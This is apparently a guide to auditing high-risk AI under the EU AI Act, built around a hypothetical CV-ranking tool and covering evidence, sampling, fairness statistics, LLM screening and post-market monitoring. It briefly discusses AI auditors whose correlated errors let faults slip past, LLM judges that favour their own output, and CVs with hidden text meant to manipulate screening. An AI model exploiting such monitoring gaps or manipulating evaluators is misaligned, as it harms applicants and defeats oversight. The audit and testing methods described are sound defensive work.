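| 9, risk management | Each known risk of unfair ranking has an owner, a measure and a test result from the past year | Entries that staff changed after a complaint or test, with the results of the retest | A risk register with a new date and the same text as last year |
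| 10, data governance | The training CVs cover the countries and kinds of job for which employers use the tool | Counts by country, job and period, compared with live applications | A data sheet that calls the data "representative" |
| 12, record-keeping | An auditor can trace any ranking to its input, score and model version | Successful reconstruction of rankings that the auditor picks | A log extract that the provider picks |
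| 14, human oversight | Recruiters can disagree with a ranking and sometimes do | Observed sessions and records of overruled rankings | Training certificates and an "approved" click on every file |
| 15, accuracy | The live version reaches the accuracy stated in the instructions for each main kind of job | Fresh tests of the live version, broken down by kind of job | One overall figure from an earlier release |
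| 26, deployers' duties | The employer has a competent person who can suspend use | That person suspends the tool on a test vacancy | A contract clause in which the employer promises oversight |

### Independence and access

Internal auditors know the system, cost less and can repeat the audit often, but their careers depend on the company they are judging. External auditors are more independent, although the provider usually pays them, and they may have seen the same fault elsewhere. They also need time to learn the system.

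Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence is a matter of degree. They give separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's own AI shares components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade counts for the whole audit. An outside firm paid by the provider ranks above an internal team but below an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone else and has enforceable rights of access. Logs under the provider's control score only 1 for evidence, so hiring an outside firm adds little if it works from those logs alone. For the CV-ranking tool, the auditors can compare the logs with records that employers hold and the provider cannot edit.

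Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their scheme for AI agents that act with little supervision. They consider a conventional audit sufficient for a classifier that scores applications for a human to decide on. Shared components still matter, however, if the auditors use AI to read thousands of CVs. Suppose the provider's automated check and the auditors' model each miss 20% of faulty rankings. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same 4% of faulty rankings. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, that share rises to 12%. Adding more models of the same kind would help little. By a formula Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from survey statistics, *n* reviewers with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two. The correlation is hard to know in advance, so the auditors should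 use a model from a different family and have a person recheck the cases on which a finding depends.

Query access, also called black-box access, lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and auditors can repeat queries as often as they like. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for more, including access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and to information about its training and deployment. The two positions are compatible. With query access, an auditor can compare the outputs for two CVs that differ only in a name or a career break, but cannot tell whether the training data left out applicants from one country.

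Weights can help to explain a suspicious result, but interpreting them takes specialist skill, and providers guard them as trade secrets. The weights also don't show what was in the training data. For the CV-ranking tool, query access to the live service, training data and complete logs would answer most questions. The auditors could reserve the right to examine the weights on the provider's premises if a result remained unexplained. They should agree these terms in writing before the work starts, including how they will protect applicants' personal data.

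### From documents to individual decisions

The auditors then collect the technical documentation, instructions for use, risk register, test reports, release history, complaints and contracts. These show how the provider intends the system to work, and the auditors have to check separately whether it works that way. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a company that promised to keep candidates' profiles for one year. The year restarted whenever a profile was updated with new information, so the company kept most of its database indefinitely. An auditor who accepted the written policy as proof would have missed this, but checking the age of the oldest profiles would have revealed it.

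A genuine record may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the collection finished, which population it covers, and what it leaves out and why. They cite a verification company that had to exclude 82 of its 3,413 web addresses because its readings of them might have been partial; 74 of the readings had stopped at exactly the maximum file size. The CV-ranking tool's records could be cut off in the same way if the provider's export function stops at 100,000 rows, leaving a file that is supposed to cover a year with only two and a half months of applications.

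The auditors trace individual cases to see what happened to real applicants. They follow each CV from the original document through the parsed fields, model version, score and rank to what the recruiter saw, what the recruiter decided and what the employer told the applicant. They should pick the cases from the employer's inbox rather than the tool's logs, because an application the parser failed to read may never have reached the logs. They should also compare the number of applications received with the number ranked.

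Random sampling lets auditors estimate how common a fault is, but it can miss rare ones. If a fault affects 1% of applications, or 400 people a month, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. With 300 cases, the chance falls to 5%. Risk-based sampling selects cases where faults are likely, such as those with unusual CV formats, career breaks or very low scores. It finds more faults per hour, but auditors cannot use it to estimate how common they are overall. The ICO suggests that providers combine both when staff review a tool's outputs, with extra reviews for ambiguous inputs, unexpected outputs and signs of bias. Auditors can do the same, provided they report the two samples separately.

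### Watching reviewers and testing controls

Auditors should watch recruiters use the tool on ordinary vacancies. They can note whether recruiters read each CV before or after seeing its rank, how long they spend on it and how far down the list they go. An average employer receives about 330 applications a month through the tool. If its recruiters open only the first 30, the tool has in effect rejected the other 300, even if a person carefully approves everyone on the shortlist.

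People work more carefully when someone is watching, so the auditors should compare their notes with timestamps from weeks when they weren't observing. With the employer's consent, they can also create a vacancy with fictional applicants, place a strong candidate near the bottom of the ranking and see whether anyone notices. The ICO's auditors found that where AI providers had no formal process for reviewing outputs, the reviewers typically had no training and worked inconsistently.

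The auditors test a control by making it operate. For human oversight, they ask an employer to suspend the tool on a test vacancy and measure how long the suspension takes. For release approval, they pick three past releases and check that the test results and signatures exist and predate the launch. For access rights, they compare the list of people who can change the model with the current staff list. The statistical tests of the model's accuracy and fairness also belong at this stage.

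### Grading and writing a finding

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) on nine government algorithms, contains a grading scheme that other auditors can copy. The Court's auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or not effective, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one of the most important points, so good privacy work could not make up for poor access control. At least two people graded each algorithm before the whole team compared the results, and the organisations could respond with further documents before the grades became final.

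Auditors working under the Act should also record whether a finding is a breach of the law, separately from its grade. A missing signature may breach the Act without harming anyone, but the provider must still correct it.

A complete finding has five parts. This invented one for the CV-ranking tool has the grade "high":

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Article 17(1)(d) requires tests at set intervals. The provider's quality policy promises a test for unfair treatment of career breaks before every release. |
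| Condition | The release of 1 March 2029 went live at all 120 employers without that test. In a random sample of 300 applications from March, the new parser labelled parental leave as an unexplained gap in 18. When the auditors corrected the label and resubmitted those CVs, 11 moved onto the first page of the ranking. |
| Cause | A supplier had updated the parser. The release checklist calls for the test only when the model changes, and nobody is responsible for checking suppliers' updates. |
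| Effect | The parser probably mislabelled about 2,400 of the month's 40,000 applications. With a sample of this size, the plausible range is roughly 1,500 to 3,700. Women take parental leave more often than men, so the fault may discriminate against women. |
| Action | The head of engineering restores the old parser by 13 April. By 20 April, the product manager re-ranks applications for open vacancies, informs employers and lists the closed vacancies affected. The head of quality adds suppliers' components to the checklist by 31 May. The auditors retest by 30 June. |

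If the provider doesn't know the cause, it might restore the old parser without changing the checklist, and the next supplier update could cause the same kind of fault. The auditors should report a finding this serious on the day they confirm it, rather than waiting for the final report, so that the people responsible for incidents can decide what to do about the applicants already affected.

### Agreeing fixes and checking them

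Each action needs one named owner with the authority and budget to complete it, a date, and a description of the evidence that will close it. An action such as "improve testing" cannot be closed because nobody can say when it is finished. If a repair will take months, the owner also needs a temporary measure, such as sending every CV with a career break to a recruiter for individual review. Management may dispute the facts or accept a minor weakness, provided a senior manager signs the reasons, but it cannot accept a breach of the Act this way.

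The owner reports that an action is complete, but the auditors should decide whether to close it. For the parser, they should draw a new sample from the live service, because the old 18 CVs would show only that the engineers had fixed those cases. The auditors should also check that the next supplier update went through the new checklist. The provider's management should regularly see a list of overdue findings with the age of each, because an inspector may later ask why they are still open.

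### Nine algorithms of the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied a framework from the court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It explains that the government had no such set of basic requirements. The framework covers governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles apply to all four. It pairs each risk with a question. For the risk that a model stops working in practice, for instance, auditors ask whether anyone monitors its output.

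The Court chose algorithms that were in use, affected many people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems. It also wanted a range of policy areas and technologies. Its auditors relied on documents, interviews and observations during the interviews, and they had access to the models. Three of the nine algorithms passed: one that matched traffic fines to vehicle owners, one that helped to check welfare payments and one that helped to decide whether people were medically fit to drive. Because the Court had looked for risky cases, it warned against drawing conclusions about the government as a whole. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and both of the complex ones failed.

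The most common weakness was ordinary IT management. Six organisations did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to staff who needed it. Some also treated the absence of error messages as proof that their system had processed everyone correctly. The agency for identity data had outsourced the algorithm that checks passport photos without clear agreements in the contract. The agency did not know which variables the algorithm used and could not check whether it still worked properly. Most organisations did not check for bias. The Court did not measure it either, so it could not rule bias out.

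The state secretary responsible for digitalisation asked officials to judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use during the repairs, and accepted their assurance that this was possible. Several organisations disputed the findings. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

The Netherlands Court of Audit was examining three algorithms in 2025, as in previous years, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, which had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems against the benefits. In February 2026, justice inspectors criticised errors in the algorithms that the probation service uses to predict reoffending, as Dutch News reported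 in *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

In 2026, the Court applied the same framework to iTrechter, which the police use to search data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for signs of crime. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled well or partly. But the police team involved did not record the outcomes of the system's hits, so nobody could tell how many had led to a useful result. The police had also not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires, an omission the Court had already found in 2022 for a different police system that forecasts where crime will occur.

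### Recruitment tools in the United Kingdom

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers and providers of AI tools that find, screen and select job candidates. Participation was voluntary, so the firms may not represent the whole market. The ICO examined the same ten areas at each firm, including data minimisation, transparency, bias and human review. Its auditors mainly read policies, interviewed staff and reviewed design documents and management information, rather than running the tools. The audits excluded generative AI and biometric tools such as emotion detection.

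Many providers monitored accuracy and bias, but one had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, on the basis that its results were "at least better than random". Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender and ethnicity, often from a candidate's name, and used the guesses to monitor bias, but the ICO considered them too inaccurate for this. One provider's privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back, so neither explained what happened to their data.

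The ICO made 296 recommendations. The firms accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, but the evidence about what they did afterwards is less clear. The report states that the ICO followed up with certain firms that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations. The ICO's (2024) news release on the report announced that the firms had implemented the recommended actions, but it also quoted one firm as still "actively working to implement" its agreed actions. The report's more cautious wording is safer to rely on, and it does not establish that the firms implemented all 296 recommendations.

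In March 2026, the ICO turned to employers. *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) invited organisations to respond to a consultation by 29 May. The providers audited in 2024 had designed their tools only to support human decisions, but an audit of providers could not establish whether employers used them that way. The auditors of the CV-ranking tool will learn how employers use it only at the ones they visit.

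## Testing the data and the model

The statistical tests in an operational audit examine the data behind a model and the results it produces. Articles 10 and 15 of the Act supply the criteria but set no numerical thresholds, so the provider and its auditors have to decide how many errors are acceptable and how large a sample they need to check.

### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 covers the training data a model learns from, the validation data developers use to tune it, and the testing data they hold back to measure the result. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires all three to adequately reflect the people, places and circumstances the provider intends the system for, and to be as complete and correct as possible. *Recital 67*, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the same standard to labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to predict. A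 provider should be able to show that it looked for errors in its data and what it did about those it found, but it does not have to prove that the data contain none.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which gives auditors a figure to check. The system must also perform consistently throughout its life, cope with faults in its environment, and resist attackers who tamper with training data or craft inputs to mislead the model. In the Omnibus, the European Union added a rule that a system counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirement, but not the others, if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

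*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The standards that might settle the details are late. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, still listed the drafts on dataset quality (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) as under development. The dataset standard will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. Until the standards are ready, auditors can borrow methods from published international ones such as the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, though following them gives no presumption of conformity. *From Legal Text to AI-specific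 Risk Sources* (2026) offers a checklist drawn from Articles 9 to 15 that includes inaccurate labels, an unsuitable quantity of data and data poisoning.

### Testing the data

Auditors can start by checking where the data came from. Article 10 requires the provider to address the origin of its data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. For the CV-ranking tool, the auditors might draw 200 training CVs at random and ask the provider to show which employer supplied each one, when, and what the applicant had been told. An untraceable CV is itself a finding, because nobody can establish whether the provider was allowed to use it. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) concludes that the legal requirements largely match good data-engineering practice, so a well-run team should already have many of these records.

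Auditors should count missing values separately by country, kind of job and group. People who are missing from the data altogether are harder to notice than missing values. If employers delete rejected applicants' CVs after a few months to comply with data protection law, their archives will consist mostly of CVs from people who got the job. A model trained on such an archive will have few examples of good applicants whom recruiters overlooked.

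Labels in recruitment usually come from past decisions, such as an invitation to interview, which may not reflect whether the applicant could do the job. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) mentions an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". To estimate label errors, two experienced recruiters can independently judge a random sample without seeing the original labels, and a third can settle disagreements. If 24 of 300 labels are wrong, the error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 11%. The auditors should also compare error rates between groups. If the labels undervalue women, the model will learn to do the same, and an accuracy test against those labels will not reveal it.

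To check representativeness, auditors compare the make-up of the training data with that of live applications. Suppose one of the three Member States sends 20% of the applications but supplied only 3% of the training CVs. This gap is a warning rather than a failure, because the data only have to be representative enough for the system's purpose. Auditors then measure accuracy in that country. If it is the same as in the other two, the shortage of training data did little harm.

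Leakage means that a test contains information the model would not have in real use, which inflates the result. For example, one person may send almost the same CV to five employers. If three copies are in the training data and two in the testing data, the model is being tested on near-copies of its training data. A field such as "interview room booked" also leaks information because it reveals the outcome. Auditors can search both sets for near-identical CVs, remove every field that recruiters fill in after the ranking, and retest on applications that arrived after the training data end. If accuracy falls from 92% to 84%, the lower figure belongs in the instructions for use.

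### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital model in the United States performed much worse in use than its vendor had reported. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, made the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

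Much of the gap came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little use to hospitals. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection.

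*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the same model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version's AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. This time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But when the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, and the threshold required was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients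 or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The second version was already sending alerts during that study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. The measured accuracy may therefore be too high. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure included many people whom the emergency department had sent home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from sepsis patients.

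The auditors of the CV-ranking tool can face the same problem. If half of all applicants plainly lack a required licence, the tool will sort them correctly and have a high overall accuracy, however it ranks the rest. The auditors should therefore also report accuracy among the plausible applicants and ask the provider how it defined a correct ranking.

### Errors by group: a worked example

Suppose experienced recruiters read a random sample of CVs without seeing the tool's scores and judge 1,000 men and 400 women to be qualified. The tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant if it ranks them below the CVs that recruiters normally open. It wrongly rejects 80 of the men (8%) and 44 of the women (11%), a gap of 3 percentage points.

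Another sample would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the result varies from sample to sample:

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 400) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points. The data are therefore consistent both with a tool that treats the two groups alike and with one that wrongly rejects women at nearly twice the rate for men.

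Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulae for working out in advance how many people such a test needs. With groups of equal size, the number of qualified people in each is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.03² ≈ 1,500

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists, at 80%. The original sample had a power of only about 39%, so it would miss a real 3-point gap roughly six times in ten. Adding men would hardly help, because with 400 women the power stays below 50% however many men the auditors add. With 1,000 men, they could reach 80% by finding about 2,400 women.

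Smaller gaps need far larger samples. The last column assumes that 30% of applicants are qualified:

| Wrong rejections, men and women | Qualified people needed per group | Applicants to review per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 13% | 590 | 2,000 |
| 8% and 11% | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 8% and 10% | 3,200 | 10,700 |
| 8% and 9% | 12,200 | 40,700 |

The tool handles 40,000 applications a month, which provides enough CVs to detect a 3-point gap, but reading 10,000 CVs at three minutes each takes 500 hours. The auditors should count each applicant once, because five applications from one person carry less information than applications from five people.

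A provider might treat the original result as a pass and report "no statistically significant difference between men and women". That statement is true, but a provider could make it about almost any tool by testing few enough people. If the 3-point gap is real, and women send half of the month's 12,000 qualified applications, the tool hides 180 more qualified women from recruiters each month than it would at the men's error rate.

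The remedy is to require evidence that the gap is small. Before the test, the auditors set the largest gap they will tolerate, say 2 points. The tool passes if the whole interval lies below 2 and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes 2, as it does here, the result is inconclusive, and the auditors record an open finding with a date for a larger test. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the usual hypotheses in this way. If the tool wrongly rejected 8% of qualified people in both groups, the test would need about 2,900 of them from each group to give the tool an 80% chance of passing. Even if the tool passed, a court could still find discrimination in a gap smaller than 2 points.

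In the meantime, the auditors can read the CVs of the 44 rejected women. If 20 of the CVs contain a career break, the break may be a cause of the rejections, and the auditors can test this by resubmitting those CVs without it.

Smaller groups often have too few people for a reliable test. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for fairness audits of clinical models, estimated that detecting a 5-point gap in its chosen measure would take roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups had that many. The median size was 308, and the smallest group, Black patients without insurance, had 30. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that in a tiny group, even the most extreme result may be due to chance. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group of four by chance one time in sixteen. Testing many groups also makes false alarms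 more likely. Across 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a perfectly fair tool has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. Auditors should name the main comparisons beforehand and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Comparing men with women requires each applicant's sex, which is ordinary personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation belong to the GDPR's "special categories", which organisations may process only in exceptional cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out one such case, which the Omnibus moved there from Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk systems may use these data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and only if all six conditions hold:

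- **(a)** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- **(b)** Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- **(c)** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- **(d)** No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- **(e)** The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
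- **(f)** Its records of processing explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not do.

The GDPR's other rules still apply. The Omnibus also opened this route to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but does not require its use in those cases. According to recital 9, providers can already use it to prepare for the high-risk rules.

Condition (a) largely determines the order of work. The provider of the CV-ranking tool should first submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a name suggesting a particular ethnic origin. If the results don't show how the tool treats real applicants, the provider can ask applicants to state their ethnic origin voluntarily. But if a minority makes up 5% of qualified applicants, finding 1,500 of its members takes 100,000 applications even if everyone answers, which is two and a half months of the tool's entire traffic.

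Condition (d) makes this harder still. Read literally, it stops 120 employers from sending their applicants' ethnic data to the provider for one large test, and it may keep an outside audit firm from seeing the data at all. The sepsis researchers solved a similar problem with medical records by running the same analysis separately in each health system and pooling only the results. Employers could do the same, because the calculation needs only four totals: the qualified applicants in each group and the wrong rejections among them. Very small totals can still identify people, so an employer with only two qualified applicants from a minority should leave out its totals for that group or combine several months of data.

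### Calibration, stability and feedback loops

A score is calibrated if the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If the tool gives 1,000 applicants a 70% chance of being qualified, about 700 of them should be. Auditors group applicants into score bands and compare the predicted share of qualified applicants with the actual share, separately for each demographic group. Calibration matters little if recruiters use only the ranking, but it matters a great deal if an employer ignores everyone who scores below 50%. When the share of qualified applicants differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot be calibrated for both and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both. The provider therefore has to choose which measure to prioritize and should explain its choice in the documentation.

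To test stability, the auditors change details that should not affect the ranking, such as the file format, the date style, the order of sections or a single typing error. They then count how many CVs move into or out of the group that recruiters see. If converting 500 CVs from Word to PDF moves 15 of them, the format alone determines whether recruiters see the CV for 3% of those applicants. The auditors should also make changes that should lower the score, such as deleting a required qualification, and check that it falls. Because Article 15 covers deliberate manipulation, the test files should include CVs with hidden text intended to influence the software.

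Removing names from CVs does not hide applicants' ethnic origin from a tool, because languages, schools and voluntary work can also reveal it. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of 620 CVs and nine language models, examines such clues. Auditors should vary them as well as names when testing a tool.

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs become its later training data. If an employer's recruiters open only the first 30 of 330 CVs, the other 300 get no new label. If the provider then retrains the model every month on interview invitations, the model repeatedly learns that people it ranked low do not get interviews. Article 15 requires providers to reduce such loops as far as possible in systems that continue to learn after sale, and Article 10 specifically mentions them in its requirement to examine data for bias.

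Auditors can measure the feedback loop by checking what share of recent training labels comes from applicants the tool ranked near the top. They can also interrupt it by having recruiters read a random 1% of all applications, or 400 a month. The recruiters' judgements show which suitable applicants the tool is missing and give the provider training labels that the tool's ranking has not influenced.

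### Systems that contain a language model

The CV-ranking tool's own model does one job, and the tool's provider controls every version of it. The provider might add another company's general language model to score each CV and write a short summary for recruiters. All the tests above would still apply, but the new model's answers may change from one run to the next, its supplier may change the model, and a summary has no single correct wording to compare it with.

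To account for variable answers, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models assess 210 CVs for 14 jobs, with 20 runs per CV, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Auditors can do the same and report how often a CV is shortlisted in some runs but not others, since a real applicant gets only one run. In the sample-size calculation, however, 100 CVs run 20 times still count as 100 applicants.

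The form of the question also affected the answers. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the CV every time. The models detected between 26% and 87% of the removals when asked directly whether the qualifications were there. In head-to-head comparisons, all four models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. The cutoff score that best matched a model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a provider that changes models must set its threshold again. A language model wrote the CVs, and the researchers tested general models with their own prompts, so these percentages may not hold for a commercial product. Auditors should test the live system's exact prompts and show every pair of CVs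 in both orders, because otherwise they may mistake a preference for the second CV for a bias against the candidate shown first.

A supplier's update can reverse the direction of a model's bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with paired CVs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. The later models showed either no significant racial gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants, and they favoured women or neither sex. One old model is weak evidence for a trend, but the differences between models are enough to show that test results for one model do not carry over to its successor. The provider should lock the version it uses, keep a private set of test CVs, and rerun the full set before it accepts an update.

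The provider also depends on the supplier for information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for providers of recruitment systems. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that a provider that builds on another company's model may be unable to collect the technical evidence it needs, although it remains responsible for compliance. The written agreement under Article 25(4) should entitle the provider to that evidence and to notice of updates. If developing a system does not involve training a model, Article 10(6) applies the data rules only to testing data. It is debatable whether this covers a provider that only writes prompts for a finished model, because someone trained that model. Either way, the provider's own test data must meet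 the data rules in full.

When a summary has no reference answer to compare it with, auditors can use a list of questions instead. Two people who do not know the applicant's group check whether the CV supports each statement, whether the summary omits a required qualification, and whether it uses words of praise or doubt that the facts do not justify. The last question deserves the most attention. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that the factual parts of CV summaries stayed stable when names changed, while bias concentrated in the evaluative wording, so an audit that checked only the facts would have passed those summaries.

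The test material should resemble what the live system receives, including the employers' own adverts and applications written with AI. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the words in a job advert can trigger gender and racial bias in the models that screen applicants. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) paired eleven models that wrote applications with nine that judged them, and found that the judges tended to favour their own output. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 qualified candidates lost their place purely because of the model they had used to write. That error rate of about 7% is close to the 8% for men in the worked example, and a test set of CVs written entirely by people would not detect these errors.

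## Monitoring a system in use

An audit examines one version of a system over a few weeks. Between audits, the provider relies on post-market monitoring, the planned collection and review of data on how the system performs after release. This monitoring is meant to help providers learn from the use of their systems and correct faults in time, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*.

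### The plan under Article 72

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the requirements it met when first sold, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy. A dashboard that shows only whether the servers are running would not be enough. Providers can scale their monitoring to the technology and its risks.

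Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, the CV-ranking tool receives applications from job boards, some of which may use AI to recommend vacancies. If a board changes its recommendations, the tool receives applications from different people.

Monitoring has to follow a written plan, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* makes part of the technical documentation. The provider must complete that documentation before the first sale, so the provider of the CV-ranking tool must have a plan by January 2028, before any employer has used the tool. The documentation also explains why the chosen metrics suit the system and states the accuracy the provider expects, overall and for specific groups, and these accuracy figures are the plan's first reference values.

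The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Recital 41 explains that uniform conditions should be set only where strictly necessary and that providers can now fit monitoring to their own organisation. It describes the template as voluntary. Article 72(4) is less clear, because it still mentions "using the template" when a product manufacturer or bank adds AI monitoring to a plan it already has under other law. The legislators probably did not mean to bind only those companies, but such a company should either use the template or record why it did not.

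Until the guidance arrives, a provider can work from the non-binding guide to post-market monitoring by AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisor. One of its two running examples is a tool that recommends staff for promotion, which is close to recruitment. The guide predates the Omnibus and gives the old deadline, but its method should remain useful. AESIA expects the Commission's working group to base the European guides on the Spanish ones.

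AESIA's guide advises providers to choose indicators for each risk in the risk register, covering the AI system itself, its users' actions, the infrastructure and security. Continuous checks catch sudden changes, and periodic tests catch slow ones. The provider should keep every past result. In the guide's example, three successive accuracy tests give 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2%, which all pass the 98% minimum but together show a decline. The guide also recommends regular messages confirming that the system is working normally, because without them staff cannot tell whether a lack of alerts means that the system is healthy or that the alarm is broken.

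### What deployers must watch and pass on

Article 72 lets providers use data from deployers but does not oblige deployers to supply any. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use and to inform the provider "where relevant". An employer's monitoring duties therefore depend largely on what the provider wrote in the instructions. "Monitor performance regularly" is too vague for a personnel department to act on. In the instructions for the CV-ranking tool, the provider could instead ask each employer to report four things every month: how many applications it received, how many the tool ranked, how often recruiters shortlisted someone from outside the first 30, and what applicants complained about. The contract should repeat the request, because the provider and employer could disagree about what "where relevant"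 covers.

If the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires the employer to inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and to suspend use whether or not the provider answers. AESIA's guide is unreliable on this point because it ties suspension to cases where the deployer cannot reach the provider. Serious incidents have their own notification rules. For banks and other regulated financial institutions, complying with their own governance rules counts as monitoring.

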